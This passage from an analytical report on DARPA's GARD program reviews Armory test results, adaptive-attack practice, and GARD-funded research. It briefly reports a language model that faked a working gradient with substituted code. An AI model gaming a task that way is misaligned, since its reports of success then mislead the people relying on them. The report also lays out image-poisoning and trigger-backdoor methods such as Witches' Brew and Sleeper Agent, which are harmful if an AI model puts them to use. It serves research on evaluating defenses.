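$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{100}+\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{100}} \approx 0.07.$$

The 95% interval for the change then runs from a drop of about 9 points to a rise of about 19, so compression might help the attacker a little or make no difference. The success rate rose for all three patch sizes, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the sizes may have been tested on the same scenes and so don't count as three separate experiments.

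Two Six probably used the same images with and without compression. If so, comparing the results image by image could give a more precise answer, but the table has only totals. Images of the same scene also resemble each other, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 unrelated images would. The label "dev test data" doesn't make clear which of the two sets the images came from.

### CARLA object detection

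Armory's results for the CARLA street scenes cover only 20 test images. The attack that Two Six calls Adversarial Patch can compute gradients through the color adjustment that matches the patch to the scene's lighting. Two Six's version of Robust DPatch cannot, which may be why it is usually weaker.

| Input | Defense | Attack | mAP, no attack | mAP, under attack | Real objects correctly detected, under attack | False boxes per image, under attack |
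|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | None | Robust DPatch | 0.79 | 0.72 | 65% | 4.8 |
| Color | JPEG | Robust DPatch | 0.74 | 0.64 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Color | None | Adversarial Patch | 0.79 | 0.38 | 57% | 42.6 |
| Color and depth | None | Robust DPatch | 0.90 | 0.81 | 83% | 4.8 |
| Color and depth | Baseline | Robust DPatch | 0.89 | 0.89 | 91% | 2.1 |
| Color and depth | None | Adversarial Patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 75% | 22.6 |
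| Color and depth | Baseline | Adversarial Patch | 0.89 | 0.57 | 83% | 13.7 |

With color images, JPEG compression did worse than no defense, both with and without an attack. Two Six tested it only against Robust DPatch, which lowered the defended detector's color-image score from 0.74 to 0.64. The undefended detector fell to 0.38 under the stronger attack, so someone who saw only the defended result could overestimate the detector's robustness.

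The defense for color and depth did better. It was probably not JPEG compression alone, since Two Six's release notes describe a "robust fusion" model, a detector that combines the two kinds of input, as a baseline defense for this task. If mAP takes the place of accuracy in DARPA's formulas, this defense has a DFOM of

$$\frac{0.57-0.50}{0.90-0.50} \approx 0.18$$

against Adversarial Patch, so it recovers less than a fifth of what the attack took away.

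Against Robust DPatch, the same defense recovers 0.08 of the 0.09 lost. A new defense that recovered all of it would have a DIBD of $0.09/0.08$, or about 1.13. DARPA's target for the first phase was 1.3, so even a perfect defense would have missed it, because the attack was weak and the baseline was good. These numbers come from 20 images, so the ratio could easily change with another sample.

The small samples also make it hard to compare development and test results. With the same attack settings, Adversarial Patch lowered the undefended color detector's mAP from 0.76 to 0.54 on 31 development images, and from 0.79 to 0.38 on the 20 test images. The score under attack was 16 points lower on the test images, even though there was no defense that could have been tuned to the development images. The test images may have been harder to protect, or the difference may be partly chance. If a team's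 defense had also done 16 points worse on the test set, that alone would not have shown that the team had tuned it to the development data. Comparing the drop with the undefended detector's would be fairer.

The choice of attack made a large difference in a later set of results in Armory's documentation, apparently for the seventh round's overhead scenes. On 25 color images meant to test for missed objects, Robust DPatch lowered the undefended detector's mAP from 0.74 to 0.63, while Adversarial Patch lowered it to 0.01. On another 25 images, meant to test for false detections, Adversarial Patch produced an average of 100 false boxes per image, and the detector found none of the real objects. Detectors of this type often return at most 100 boxes, so the false ones may have crowded out the real ones.

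In the test for false detections, JPEG compression raised the color detector's mAP under Robust DPatch from 0.32 to 0.41 but lowered the share of real objects the detector found from 78% to 55%. Under Adversarial Patch, the defense for color and depth lowered mAP from 0.20 to 0.05 but raised the share of real objects found from 30% to 46%. Whether either defense worked depends on whether false alarms or missed objects matter more.

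### Following one pedestrian

In the single-object tracking test, a system must keep a box around one moving pedestrian. The main score, intersection over union (IoU), is the area where the system's box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. For example, if both boxes are 100 pixels square and the system's box is 50 pixels too far to the right, they overlap on 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33.

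Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* gives average scores for 20 development videos and 20 test videos, with video compression as the defense.

| Videos | Defense | IoU, no attack | IoU, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | None | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Development | Compression | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Test | None | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Test | Compression | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The averages don't show how much the scores varied from video to video. If we assume a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 20 videos would have a standard error of about 0.07. The attack's effect is much larger than that, so it is very likely real. The gain from compression, 0.02 on the test videos, is far too small to distinguish from chance.

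Without an attack, compression also appears harmless on the development videos, but it lowers the score by 0.07 on the test videos. Twenty videos are too few to tell whether that drop is real, though Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* also shows that compression lowers scores without an attack when the system tracks several pedestrians.

With IoU in place of accuracy, these results can be compared with DARPA's final target for video, a DIBD above 100. On the test videos, a new defense would need an IoU under attack of more than

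$$0.15 + 100 \times (0.17-0.15) = 2.15,$$

although the highest possible IoU is 1. Even if rounding has doubled the apparent gain from compression, the required score is still above 1. The baseline here was almost useless, and it was still too good for any defense to reach the target.

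## Did GARD test each defense with attacks designed against it?

GARD probably didn't do this as a rule. DARPA told GARD's teams to rely on published attacks. Neither its announcements nor the results Two Six posted with Armory describe an attack written to defeat a particular team's defense. GARD did encourage adaptive testing in other ways, mainly through a set of practice exercises from Google.

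### What the rules allowed

In its 2019 call for proposals, DARPA wrote that GARD would "rely exclusively on published attacks" to develop and evaluate defenses. Developing new attacks was out of scope for the teams it paid. If they found too few published attacks, the government would renegotiate their tasks.

The testbed team had to add new attacks as researchers published them. DARPA also let it adapt attacks to a scenario, for example to make them work on physical objects or with only black-box access. Two Six did this for the CARLA scenarios, modifying two patch attacks to account for the lighting in each scene. But such changes are the same for every defense, whereas adapting an attack to a defense means targeting whatever that defense relies on.

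Academic testers had come to expect adaptive attacks, which are designed against the specific defense being tested. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of defenses, calls tests without adaptive attackers "of very limited utility." Developers usually know the published attacks and design their defenses to stop them, so a defense is likely to score well against those attacks whether or not it is robust.

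DARPA did not say what it counted as a published attack, and how strict its rule was depends on the definition. The rule excludes nearly all adaptive testing if the term means only a finished program, such as PGD with its usual loss function, but much less if it also covers published techniques. BPDA was already public in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues later got past thirteen defenses without inventing any new technique. A tester could have built a different attack for each GARD defense entirely from published techniques.

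*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) distinguishes two ways to adapt an attack. A tester can search for the best settings of an existing attack, or can invent new components to get around a particular defense, which nobody could yet automate. Tramèr and colleagues mostly adjusted settings against the ensemble diversity defense, but they needed a new objective against asymmetrical adversarial training. DARPA's rule clearly allowed testers to adjust settings, but it may have ruled out a new objective.

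Adaptive attacks could also enter the program indirectly. DARPA wanted defenses that would withstand any attack published during GARD's four years, and it expected the teams to publish their work. If an outside researcher broke a GARD defense and published the attack, the testbed team could add it to the library. This would have taken time and depended on outsiders taking an interest.

### Weaker attackers first

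An adaptive attacker usually needs to know how the defense works, but DARPA did not schedule white-box attackers, who have that knowledge, until the last phase.

This order makes some sense, because many real attackers can only query a system, and a defense that cannot stop them is not worth testing further. But it is a poor way to choose which defenses to develop, because a team could have passed two phase reviews with a defense that then failed its first white-box test. Starting with a white-box attack exposes such a defense before anyone has spent much on it. The evaluators probably did not wait that long to run white-box attacks, since Two Six was already listing white-box attackers in 2020.

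### The case for published attacks

DARPA gave no reason when it stated the rule, but one good argument for it is that results are easier to compare when every defense faces the same attacks. With custom attacks, a score partly measures the tester's effort. If a tester spends a month on one defense and a day on another, the second may look more robust only because it was tested less.

However, the same attack is not equally hard on every defense. ME-Net's accuracy, for example, fell from about 50% to 32% when Tramèr and colleagues re-tested it, while adversarial training alone gave just over 40%. If an undefended network gets almost nothing right under these attacks, and adversarial training is the baseline, ME-Net's score on DARPA's DIBD measure falls from about

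$$\frac{0.50}{0.40} = 1.25 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{0.32}{0.40} = 0.80.$$

A program that used only the first test would have ranked the two defenses in the wrong order.

Fixed attacks also make contracts simpler. DARPA was paying several teams to reach the same numerical targets. If an evaluator invents an attack after a team has delivered its defense, the team could not have known what it had to withstand and may reasonably complain that a rival faced an easier attack. Announcing the attacks in advance avoids this dispute, but it makes the test less realistic because real attackers don't announce theirs.

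The strongest argument is that published attacks set a minimum standard. A defense that fails against a known attack doesn't need to be tested with a custom one, and developers do not always run even the basic checks. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini, describes how he broke a published defense that depends on a randomly chosen key. His attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, although it made large changes, up to a quarter of the full range of pixel values. He also found that the developers' tests departed in several important ways from the checklist in the 2019 testing guide. For example, they had not tried an attack that averages over the possible keys, which the guide calls for whenever a defense is random.

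A common set of attacks and checks could have exposed such a problem before publication. This supports using published attacks as the first test of a defense, but not as the only one.

### Which scenarios included adaptive attackers

After GARD's sixth round, Armory's documentation described ten scenarios for evasion attacks. The descriptions of two of them, speaker identification and basic image classification, mention "black-box, white-box, and adaptive attacks." The other eight descriptions do not mention adaptive attackers. Those eight scenarios include all the CARLA scenarios, which made up much of the later testing.

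In the CARLA descriptions, "adaptive" means that software adjusts a patch's colors to match the lighting of the scene. The adjustment doesn't take the defense into account.

Two Six supplied no adaptive attack even for the two scenarios that mention adaptive attackers. The scenario descriptions show that someone planning the tests thought such attackers mattered, but not that the evaluators ever ran adaptive attacks themselves.

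### Practice on broken defenses

Google's contribution came closer to the academic norm. In 2020, Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, who had helped write the 2019 guide, released a self-study course in testing defenses. DARPA included it among GARD's public tools in 2021 and called the defenses in it "test dummies." Each represents a common idea for protecting a model and is known to be broken, and students have to work out how. DARPA also mentioned "training materials" from GARD, but the Google course is the only example it described.

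Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* presents the dummies as a way to teach developers common approaches to defense. This description could mislead a reader into copying the dummies.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reused the course to test whether language models could break defenses without human help. They counted 24 exercises, all simplified versions of defenses from the literature. The exercises probably cover only about a dozen distinct defenses, since in their results 22 of them form 11 pairs with identical accuracy without an attack.

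They had the models work through four steps, which they say mirror what a human tester does. A student could approach an exercise in the same way:

1. Get the defended model to run, so that it takes in a picture and returns a probability for each label.
2. Make every part of it differentiable, so that a gradient can pass from the answer back to the picture. Defenses that clean the picture first, or reject suspicious ones, often block the gradient. This is usually the hardest step.
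3. Try a one-step attack, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend it to an attack with many steps, such as PGD, and measure the accuracy that remains.

The third step catches mistakes made in the second, so it is useful even though the attack in the fourth is stronger. In one case, a language model removed an operation that blocked the gradient and substituted code that returned the sum of the pixel values. The resulting gradient was not zero, so it appeared to work, but following it did not lead to adversarial examples.

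The table shows results for five of the exercises. A tester who saw only the last row might conclude that the defense works.

| Exercise | Accuracy with no attack | Lowest accuracy any language model achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.7% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 52.4% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 85.8% | 10.5% |
| 13 | 87.5% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Exercise 10 is one of four in which no model reduced accuracy to less than half of its original value. Since all the dummies are known to be broken, the 80% means the attackers failed to find the weakness. A developer testing a new defense would see the same 80% without knowing that the defense was broken.

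The exercises are also easier than attacking defenses as researchers release them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises, but no model broke more than 11 of 51 defenses in their original form. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do. They do show that defenses are much easier to break when someone has already tidied the code, as Carlini and Kurakin did for their students.

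The course taught students to design attacks against a particular defense, a skill that GARD's standard attacks could not replace. But students who finish it have tested only the practice defenses, called dummies, and there is no sign that DARPA required its teams to test each other's defenses this way.

### The missing row in the tracking results

Armory's baseline results for tracking several pedestrians at once show what can happen when testers have a strong attack but don't adapt it to the defense. The results cover 20 development videos, with JPEG compression as the defense. The main score, HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), combines detection accuracy with identity accuracy.

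| Defense | Attack | Detection accuracy under attack | Identity accuracy under attack | HOTA, no attack | HOTA, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial Patch | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| None | Robust DPatch | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| JPEG | Robust DPatch | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| JPEG | Adversarial Patch | not tested | not tested | 0.42 | not tested |

Adversarial Patch is much stronger than the other attack, Robust DPatch, even though it ran for only 100 steps and Robust DPatch ran for 1,000. It mainly stops the tracker from detecting people. It lowers the undefended tracker's detection accuracy from 0.49 to 0.18, but identity accuracy only from 0.62 to 0.57.

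Two Six did not run Adversarial Patch against the defended tracker because, as in the street scenes, the JPEG code did not supply the gradient the attack needed. The defended tracker's only score under attack therefore comes from the weaker attack.

It would be a mistake to compare the two lowest scores in the table, 0.34 with the defense and 0.32 without it, and conclude that compression helps a little. They come from different attacks. Robust DPatch is the only attack that both systems faced, and under it the defended tracker scored 0.34 and the undefended one 0.48. On DARPA's DFOM measure, with HOTA in place of accuracy, compression gets

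$$\frac{0.34-0.48}{0.55-0.48} = -2.$$

Compression therefore hurt the tracker in this test. The tracker scored lower with compression and no attack (0.42) than it did without compression under Robust DPatch (0.48). The exact differences are uncertain because the test used only 20 videos, but none of the results favor the defense.

Adversarial Patch never ran against the defended tracker, so the empty cells don't show whether compression stops the attack. The 0.34 is an upper bound on how well the defended tracker performs under attack on these videos, because a stronger attack could only lower it.

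DARPA's rule can't explain the gap, because BPDA was already a published way around the problem. Other researchers have since used it routinely to test patch defenses. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) used it against JPEG compression when comparing a new defense with older ones. *RADAP* (2023), which studied patches meant to fool face recognition, also used BPDA against JPEG compression and found that compression gave only weak protection.

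Two Six could also have computed the patch on the undefended tracker and then run the defended one on the resulting videos, which needs no gradient through the compressor. The patch might have been less effective than one designed for the defended system, but any result would have been more informative than an empty cell. The omission matters little for a baseline that was already doing harm, but if the evaluators tested the teams' own defenses in the same way, any defense that blocked gradients would not have faced the stronger attack.

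### Later tests by other teams

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) follows the setup of GARD's seventh evaluation but uses a more realistic attack. In GARD's version, software pasted patches onto finished CARLA images. The researchers instead had the simulator draw the patch as part of the scene, with its own lighting. They optimized the patch with a gradient-based method even though the simulator's drawing software isn't differentiable, so they must have found a substitute for the missing gradient. They also had to rebuild every scene, because the dataset GARD released lacked some of the information the simulator needed. Their attack targeted the detector, not a GARD team's defense.

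*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) did test individual defenses, using both standard and adaptive attacks. One was Segment and Complete, the defense whose developers had marked the exact outlines of the patches in APRICOT. It finds and removes the pixels that belong to a patch, but an adaptive attack easily got past it. Among the defenses that look for patches in this way, only PAD remained largely unaffected.

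The defenses Zmask and Jedi also held up relatively well. They suppress properties that a patch seems to need in order to work, such as the unusually strong responses it causes inside the network. An attacker who avoids these properties to get past the defense also weakens the patch. This is encouraging for patch defenses in general, but standard attacks alone could not have shown which defenses had this advantage.

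### Does a standard library encourage box-ticking?

Critics of standard attacks worry that an attack library makes it too easy to run a test and trust the result. A developer can run five attacks with default settings, report that the defense survived, and leave readers thinking the evaluation was thorough.

Developers of these libraries have sometimes encouraged researchers to rely on them too heavily. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* told researchers that if they used CleverHans, they could "be assured" that high accuracy on a benchmark meant a robust model. The library was meant to prevent misleading results from badly written attacks, but a well-written attack can still mislead if it is wrong for the defense. The 2020 survey that dismissed non-adaptive tests also blurred this difference by recommending ART, CleverHans and similar libraries for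 simulating adaptive attackers. The libraries contain useful parts for an adaptive attack, but researchers still have to design it.

The best reply is that developers can treat custom tests as a formality too. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving*, Carlini describes defenses that merely made it hard for attacks to follow the gradient, the same flaw that Athalye and colleagues had found in 2018. It worried him most that the developers knew about the problem and argued at length, wrongly in every case, that their defenses did not have it.

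Many defenses for self-driving cars, one of the areas closest to GARD's scenarios, also lacked custom tests. *SoK* (2022), a review of security research in that area, found that only three of eight defenses had faced any adaptive attack. In all three cases, the developers ran the test themselves and reported that the defense held. Those results may be correct, but the developers had the same incentive to stop testing early that had misled others before them.

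Who runs the test matters as well as which attacks it uses. GARD had independent testers, but its rules did not require them to design an attack for each defense. With the time and permission, an independent tester could have done so.

A shared testbed could have saved such a tester a lot of time. In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues with language models, the most successful model on real research code failed to break 40 of 51 defenses. In 20 of those 40 cases, it never got past the first step, getting the defended model running in a usable form. Human testers had also lost time on this step when rebuilding earlier defenses. With source code from every team and a common format in Armory, a GARD evaluator could have started at the second step.

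## What research did GARD pay for, and was it already under way?

GARD mostly paid university groups, several of which were already known for work on the same problems. Its research on poisoned training data largely continued earlier work at the University of Maryland. Its research on patches turned to defending object detectors, where there was much less earlier work. GARD also funded some work on new attacks, although DARPA had listed these as out of scope in its call for proposals.

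### Thirteen papers that acknowledge GARD

Researchers usually name their funders at the end of a paper. At least thirteen papers from 2020 to 2024 name GARD there or cite HR001119S0026, the number of DARPA's call for proposals. By main subject, they are:

- Attacks: *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) and *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*.
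- Defenses: *Segment and Complete*, *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021), *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023).
- Theory and general training methods: *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020), *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) and *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022).
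- Surveys and comparisons: *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020).

GARD probably paid for other papers too, so these counts don't show how DARPA divided its money.

An acknowledgment is also weak evidence of why a paper was written. *Segment and Complete* acknowledges only GARD, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* lists it as one of nine funding sources, along with Meta and Amazon. *Boosted CVaR Classification* acknowledges only a GARD agreement, titled "Provably Robust Deep Learning," but CVaR (conditional value at risk) measures how a model does on the examples it handles worst, which matters even without an attacker. The number of the DARPA contract that Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 does not appear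 in any of these thirteen papers.

### A defense that blacks out patches

*Segment and Complete*, by researchers at Johns Hopkins and Maryland, describes a defense that removes patches from a picture before an object detector sees it:

1. A small network, the segmenter, estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to a patch. The pixels above 50% form a rough mask.
2. A second step, shape completion, extends the rough mask to whole squares.
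3. The software blacks out everything under the mask.
4. An ordinary detector, which needs no retraining, runs on the result.

The team first trained the segmenter on 55,000 attacked pictures. They then ran PGD against the segmenter to create patches it missed, and trained it on those too. This is adversarial training applied to the segmenter instead of the detector, and it produced most of the measured robustness. With patches 100 pixels square and an attack aimed at the defense, the detector's mAP was 18.7% with the basic segmenter, 40.5% after the extra training and 44.0% with shape completion added.

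Shape completion comes with a proof. Call the rough mask $\hat{M}$ and the true mask $M$, and let $d(\hat{M}, M)$ be the number of pixels on which they differ. For a square patch with sides of $s$ pixels, the completed mask is certain to cover the whole patch if

$$\frac{d(\hat{M}, M)}{s^2} \le \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of errors the defender has chosen to tolerate. Suppose $s$ is 100 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, so the segmenter may get up to 1,000 pixels wrong. The software checks every possible 100-pixel square in the picture and blacks out each one that differs from the rough mask by at most 1,000 pixels. If the segmenter has stayed within its limit, the real patch must be one of those squares. The price is a slightly larger black area. With a perfect rough mask, the software would also cover a margin of up to five pixels around the patch.

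The guarantee holds only if the segmenter stays within the limit, so it does not cover an attacker who hides most of the patch from the segmenter. The team therefore still had to measure robustness by attacking the defense, using 1,000 pictures from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The table gives mAP for patches 100 pixels square.

| Defense | No attack | Attack on the detector only | Attack adapted to the defense |
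|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Adversarial training | 40.2% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| JPEG compression | 45.6% | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| *Segment and Complete* | 49.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% |

JPEG compression seems to recover about two thirds of the lost accuracy, but only about a tenth when the attacker uses BPDA. Two Six had left out this kind of test for the compression baselines in Armory.

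On DARPA's two measures, with mAP in place of accuracy and adversarial training as the baseline, the new defense scores

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{44.0-14.4}{49.0-14.4} \approx 0.86, \qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{44.0-14.4}{18.6-14.4} \approx 7.0.$$

Both scores are above the Phase 2 targets for images, 0.7 and 2, though the first is below the final target of 0.95. But the defense's developers designed the attack themselves and called it the strongest they had found. Outside testers later got past the defense easily with their own adaptive attack, so its real scores are probably much lower.

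The team also tested the defense on APRICOT, the photographs of printed patches, and reported that it cut the attacks' success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%. They had used the larger test set for training, so they measured this on the development set, which has 138 photographs of six patches. The attacks therefore succeeded in three photographs instead of 11. The printed patches could not be adapted to the segmenter, and they rarely worked even without a defense, perhaps because their designers had optimized them for other copies of the detector.

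### From Poison Frogs to Sleeper Agent

Poisoning research was well established before GARD. Researchers had poisoned simple classifiers by 2012, and Steinhardt, Koh and Liang looked for provable protection in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). In 2018, Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland published an attack called Poison Frogs. It alters correctly labeled training pictures until a network represents them internally in much the same way as the picture the attacker wants misclassified. The attack works if the victim fine-tunes a trained network, but mostly fails if the victim trains one from scratch.

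With GARD funding, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark for comparing such attacks under the same conditions. On networks trained from scratch, Poison Frogs and three other attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time. A newer attack, MetaPoison, did better, but it had to simulate steps of training on 24 networks, which took as much computing as thousands of passes through the training data. MetaPoison's five developers then all worked on *Witches' Brew*, which greatly reduced the computing the attack needed.

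Suppose the attacker wants a picture of an otter labeled "dog." Adding the otter to the training data under that label would do it, because training would then push the network's weights toward the wrong answer. But someone checking the labels would notice. Geiping and colleagues instead altered real pictures of dogs so that, together, they push the weights in nearly the same direction:

1. Take a network trained on clean data and keep its weights fixed.
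2. Compute the gradient that the otter, labeled "dog," would produce in training. This gradient concerns the weights, not the pixels.
3. Choose a small number of dog pictures to poison.
4. Adjust their pixels, within a budget, until their combined gradient points in almost the same direction as the otter's.
5. Repeat from several random starts and keep the set that matches best.

If $a$ is the otter's gradient and $p$ the combined gradient of the poisoned pictures, step 4 minimizes

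$$1 - \frac{a \cdot p}{\|a\| \, \|p\|},$$

which is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The attacker also shifts, crops and flips the poisoned pictures at random in step 4, because many developers do this in training. Without that precaution, success against such a developer was 32.5%, and with it 91%.

On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training pictures poisoned and a pixel budget of 16, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, while MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time and the method from Poison Frogs 1.25%. The attack also worked on ImageNet in 80% of cases, apparently eight out of ten, with 0.05% of the pictures poisoned. Making the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. The attack was less dependable against an unfamiliar system. When the team uploaded poisoned data to a Google service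 that trains models for customers, the target got the wrong label in one run out of five, even with a pixel budget of 32.

Each of these attacks targets one chosen picture. *Sleeper Agent* uses the same approach to make a network misclassify any picture from a given class when a trigger, such as a small colorful square, is added to the picture. The trigger never appears in the training data. Souri and colleagues also poisoned the pictures that affect training most and retrained their own copy of the network several times while making the poison. On CIFAR-10, these two steps together raised the success rate from 34% to 85%. Two older attacks that also keep the labels correct succeeded at most about 5% of the time.

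They then ran the attack against networks with existing defenses.

| Defense against *Sleeper Agent* | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 92% |
| Blending training pictures together | 70% | 91% |
| Removing statistical outliers (spectral signatures) | 37% | 90% |
| Grouping pictures by the network's internal responses | 15% | 72% |
| Adding noise to limit each picture's influence | 13% | 70% |

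Souri and colleagues concluded that these defenses either leave the attack working or reduce accuracy too much. Spectral signatures is a partial exception, since it more than halved the attack's success rate while lowering accuracy by about two points. Results varied widely with the classes involved, and the attack's success rate fell to 37% when the pixel budget was 8 instead of 16.

Both attacks soon became part of GARD's tests and are two of the four poisoning threat models in Armory's documentation. GARD thus supported research that produced attacks, and could use them under its rule about published attacks once the papers were out.

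It is unclear how this work fit DARPA's ban on developing new attacks. Both papers had other funders, including the National Science Foundation and another DARPA program, so GARD may have paid for only part of the work. DARPA had also promised to renegotiate tasks if there were too few published attacks, and the 2020 benchmark suggested that existing poisoning attacks were too weak to test defenses well.

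The overlap also makes the separation between GARD's builders and testers less clear. The University of Maryland said its GARD team aimed to develop training methods that harden networks against evasion and poisoning. Some of GARD's defense researchers had therefore devised attacks that the program used in its tests. Rival teams could read the papers and run the code, but they lacked the inventors' experience with what makes the attacks fail.

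### A proof about poisoning

Geiping and colleagues also proved a result about why matching gradients works. The victim only tries to lower the ordinary training loss, so it isn't obvious that this should help the attacker. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss and $a$ the gradient of the attacker's loss, which is low when the target gets the wrong label. In one training step, the victim moves the weights by $-\alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. If $K$ limits how fast the slope of the attacker's loss can change, that loss changes by at most

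$$-\alpha \, (a \cdot g) + \alpha^2 K \|g\|^2.$$

The first part is what the attacker gains when the two gradients point in similar directions. The second allows for the slope changing along the way. The attacker's loss is sure to fall if the first part is larger, which means

$$\alpha K < \frac{\|a\|}{\|g\|}\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. (The proposition in the main text has the ratio of lengths upside down, but the proof has it right.)

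In an invented example with only two weights, $g=(3,4)$ and $a=(4,3)$. Both vectors have length 5, $a \cdot g$ is 24, and the cosine is 0.96. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $K=10$, a normal training step by the victim lowers the attacker's loss by at least $0.24-0.025=0.215$, which moves the victim closer to the attacker's goal.

If the gradients stay aligned like this throughout training and the steps stay small enough, the slope of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero, but the loss itself may not be low enough for the target to get the wrong label. Constant alignment is also a strong assumption, because the attacker optimizes the poison for one set of weights and the victim's weights keep changing. When Geiping and colleagues tested it, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training in a poisoned network but turned negative in a clean one.

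This explains an attack, whereas DARPA mainly wanted a theory of what makes a system defensible. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* is closer to that aim. It studies what robustness guarantees are possible for models that describe each input as a combination of a few learned building blocks. Such models are easier to analyze than the large networks most developers use, and the researchers hoped others would extend their results to more complex models.

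In his interview with the Open Source Initiative, about a year before GARD ended, Draper said that "the practice is ahead of the theory." Cryptographers can relate the length of a key to the security it provides, and he wanted something similar for defended networks. He said nobody could do this yet and there was "still a long way to go."

### Established teams and neglected problems

Researchers had proposed dozens of attacks and defenses before GARD began, according to DARPA's program page. Besides Poison Frogs, University of Maryland researchers had produced altered audio clips that get past copyright filters, clothing that hides its wearer from object detectors, and fake orders that confuse trading software. Rama Chellappa of Johns Hopkins, who worked on *Segment and Complete* and *Sleeper Agent*, had helped develop Defense-GAN, one of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked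 in 2018. Researchers from Intel and Georgia Tech, later partners in GARD, had published ShapeShifter, a physical attack on the Faster R-CNN object detector, in 2018.

Hiring experienced researchers is sensible, but it makes GARD's effect harder to identify. In poisoning, the sequence from *Poison Frogs* to *MetaPoison* to *Witches' Brew* looks like one group improving its method, and that work might well have continued on other grants. GARD may have influenced its scale, since DARPA wanted defenses tested on image collections about as large as ImageNet. But researchers also had an academic reason to work at that scale, because a poisoning attack that works on a large dataset is an attractive result for a paper.

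The evidence that GARD moved researchers toward a neglected problem is stronger for patches. Several groups had attacked object detectors with patches by 2018, but the early patch defenses protected only classifiers. *Segment and Complete* discusses just three earlier lines of work on defending detectors against patches, all from 2020 or 2021, and calls the problem "severely understudied." The paper tests its defense on GARD's APRICOT and, for overhead images, uses a detector supplied with GARD's Armory. However, other groups were turning to the same problem at the time, so GARD may have sped up a shift that was already happening.

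Draper told the Open Source Initiative that industry had neglected defenses because most AI products at the time were not critical to safety. A bad movie recommendation, he said, harms nobody. He expected self-driving cars to change this. His argument gives a reason for public funding, but it applies more to companies than to universities, where researchers had been publishing defenses for years.

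None of the thirteen papers has sound, video or combined sensors in its title. Work on sound, at least, had begun outside GARD by 2017, when an attack called Houdini fooled speech recognition systems. GARD's clearest contribution in these areas is Armory's set of ready-made tests, which gave researchers common tasks to work on, though the tests aren't evidence that anyone found good defenses.

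## How do published papers test defenses now, and what part did GARD play?

Papers on image classifiers now commonly test a new defense with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and compare the result with those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Academic researchers built both, and the acknowledgments in their papers don't mention DARPA. The evidence of GARD's influence is stronger in research on adversarial patches, where a later benchmark tests a GARD-funded defense and compares its own images with APRICOT.

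### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They had noticed that even developers who tried to follow the 2019 testing guide could test their defenses poorly, which they blamed on the need to tune attacks for every new defense. They wanted a test whose result would not depend on who ran it.

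Ordinary PGD has two weaknesses that tuning has to make up for. One is its fixed step size, since the best size differs from model to model. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step as it goes:

1. Start with a step of twice the budget, so 16 if the budget is 8.
2. After 22 of 100 rounds, count how many steps raised the loss. If fewer than 75% did, halve the step size and return to the best picture found so far.
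3. Do the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check.
4. Check again after rounds 41, 57, 70 and so on, at shorter and shorter intervals.

The attack therefore searches widely at first, then refines the best result it has found. The tester only has to choose the number of rounds, which AutoAttack sets to 100.

The other weakness is that the usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a score of 10 and two other labels scores of 6 and 2. Its confidence in the correct label is about 98%. If a developer multiplies every score by 100, the classifier's answers stay the same, but its confidence gets so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD can't tell how to change the input.

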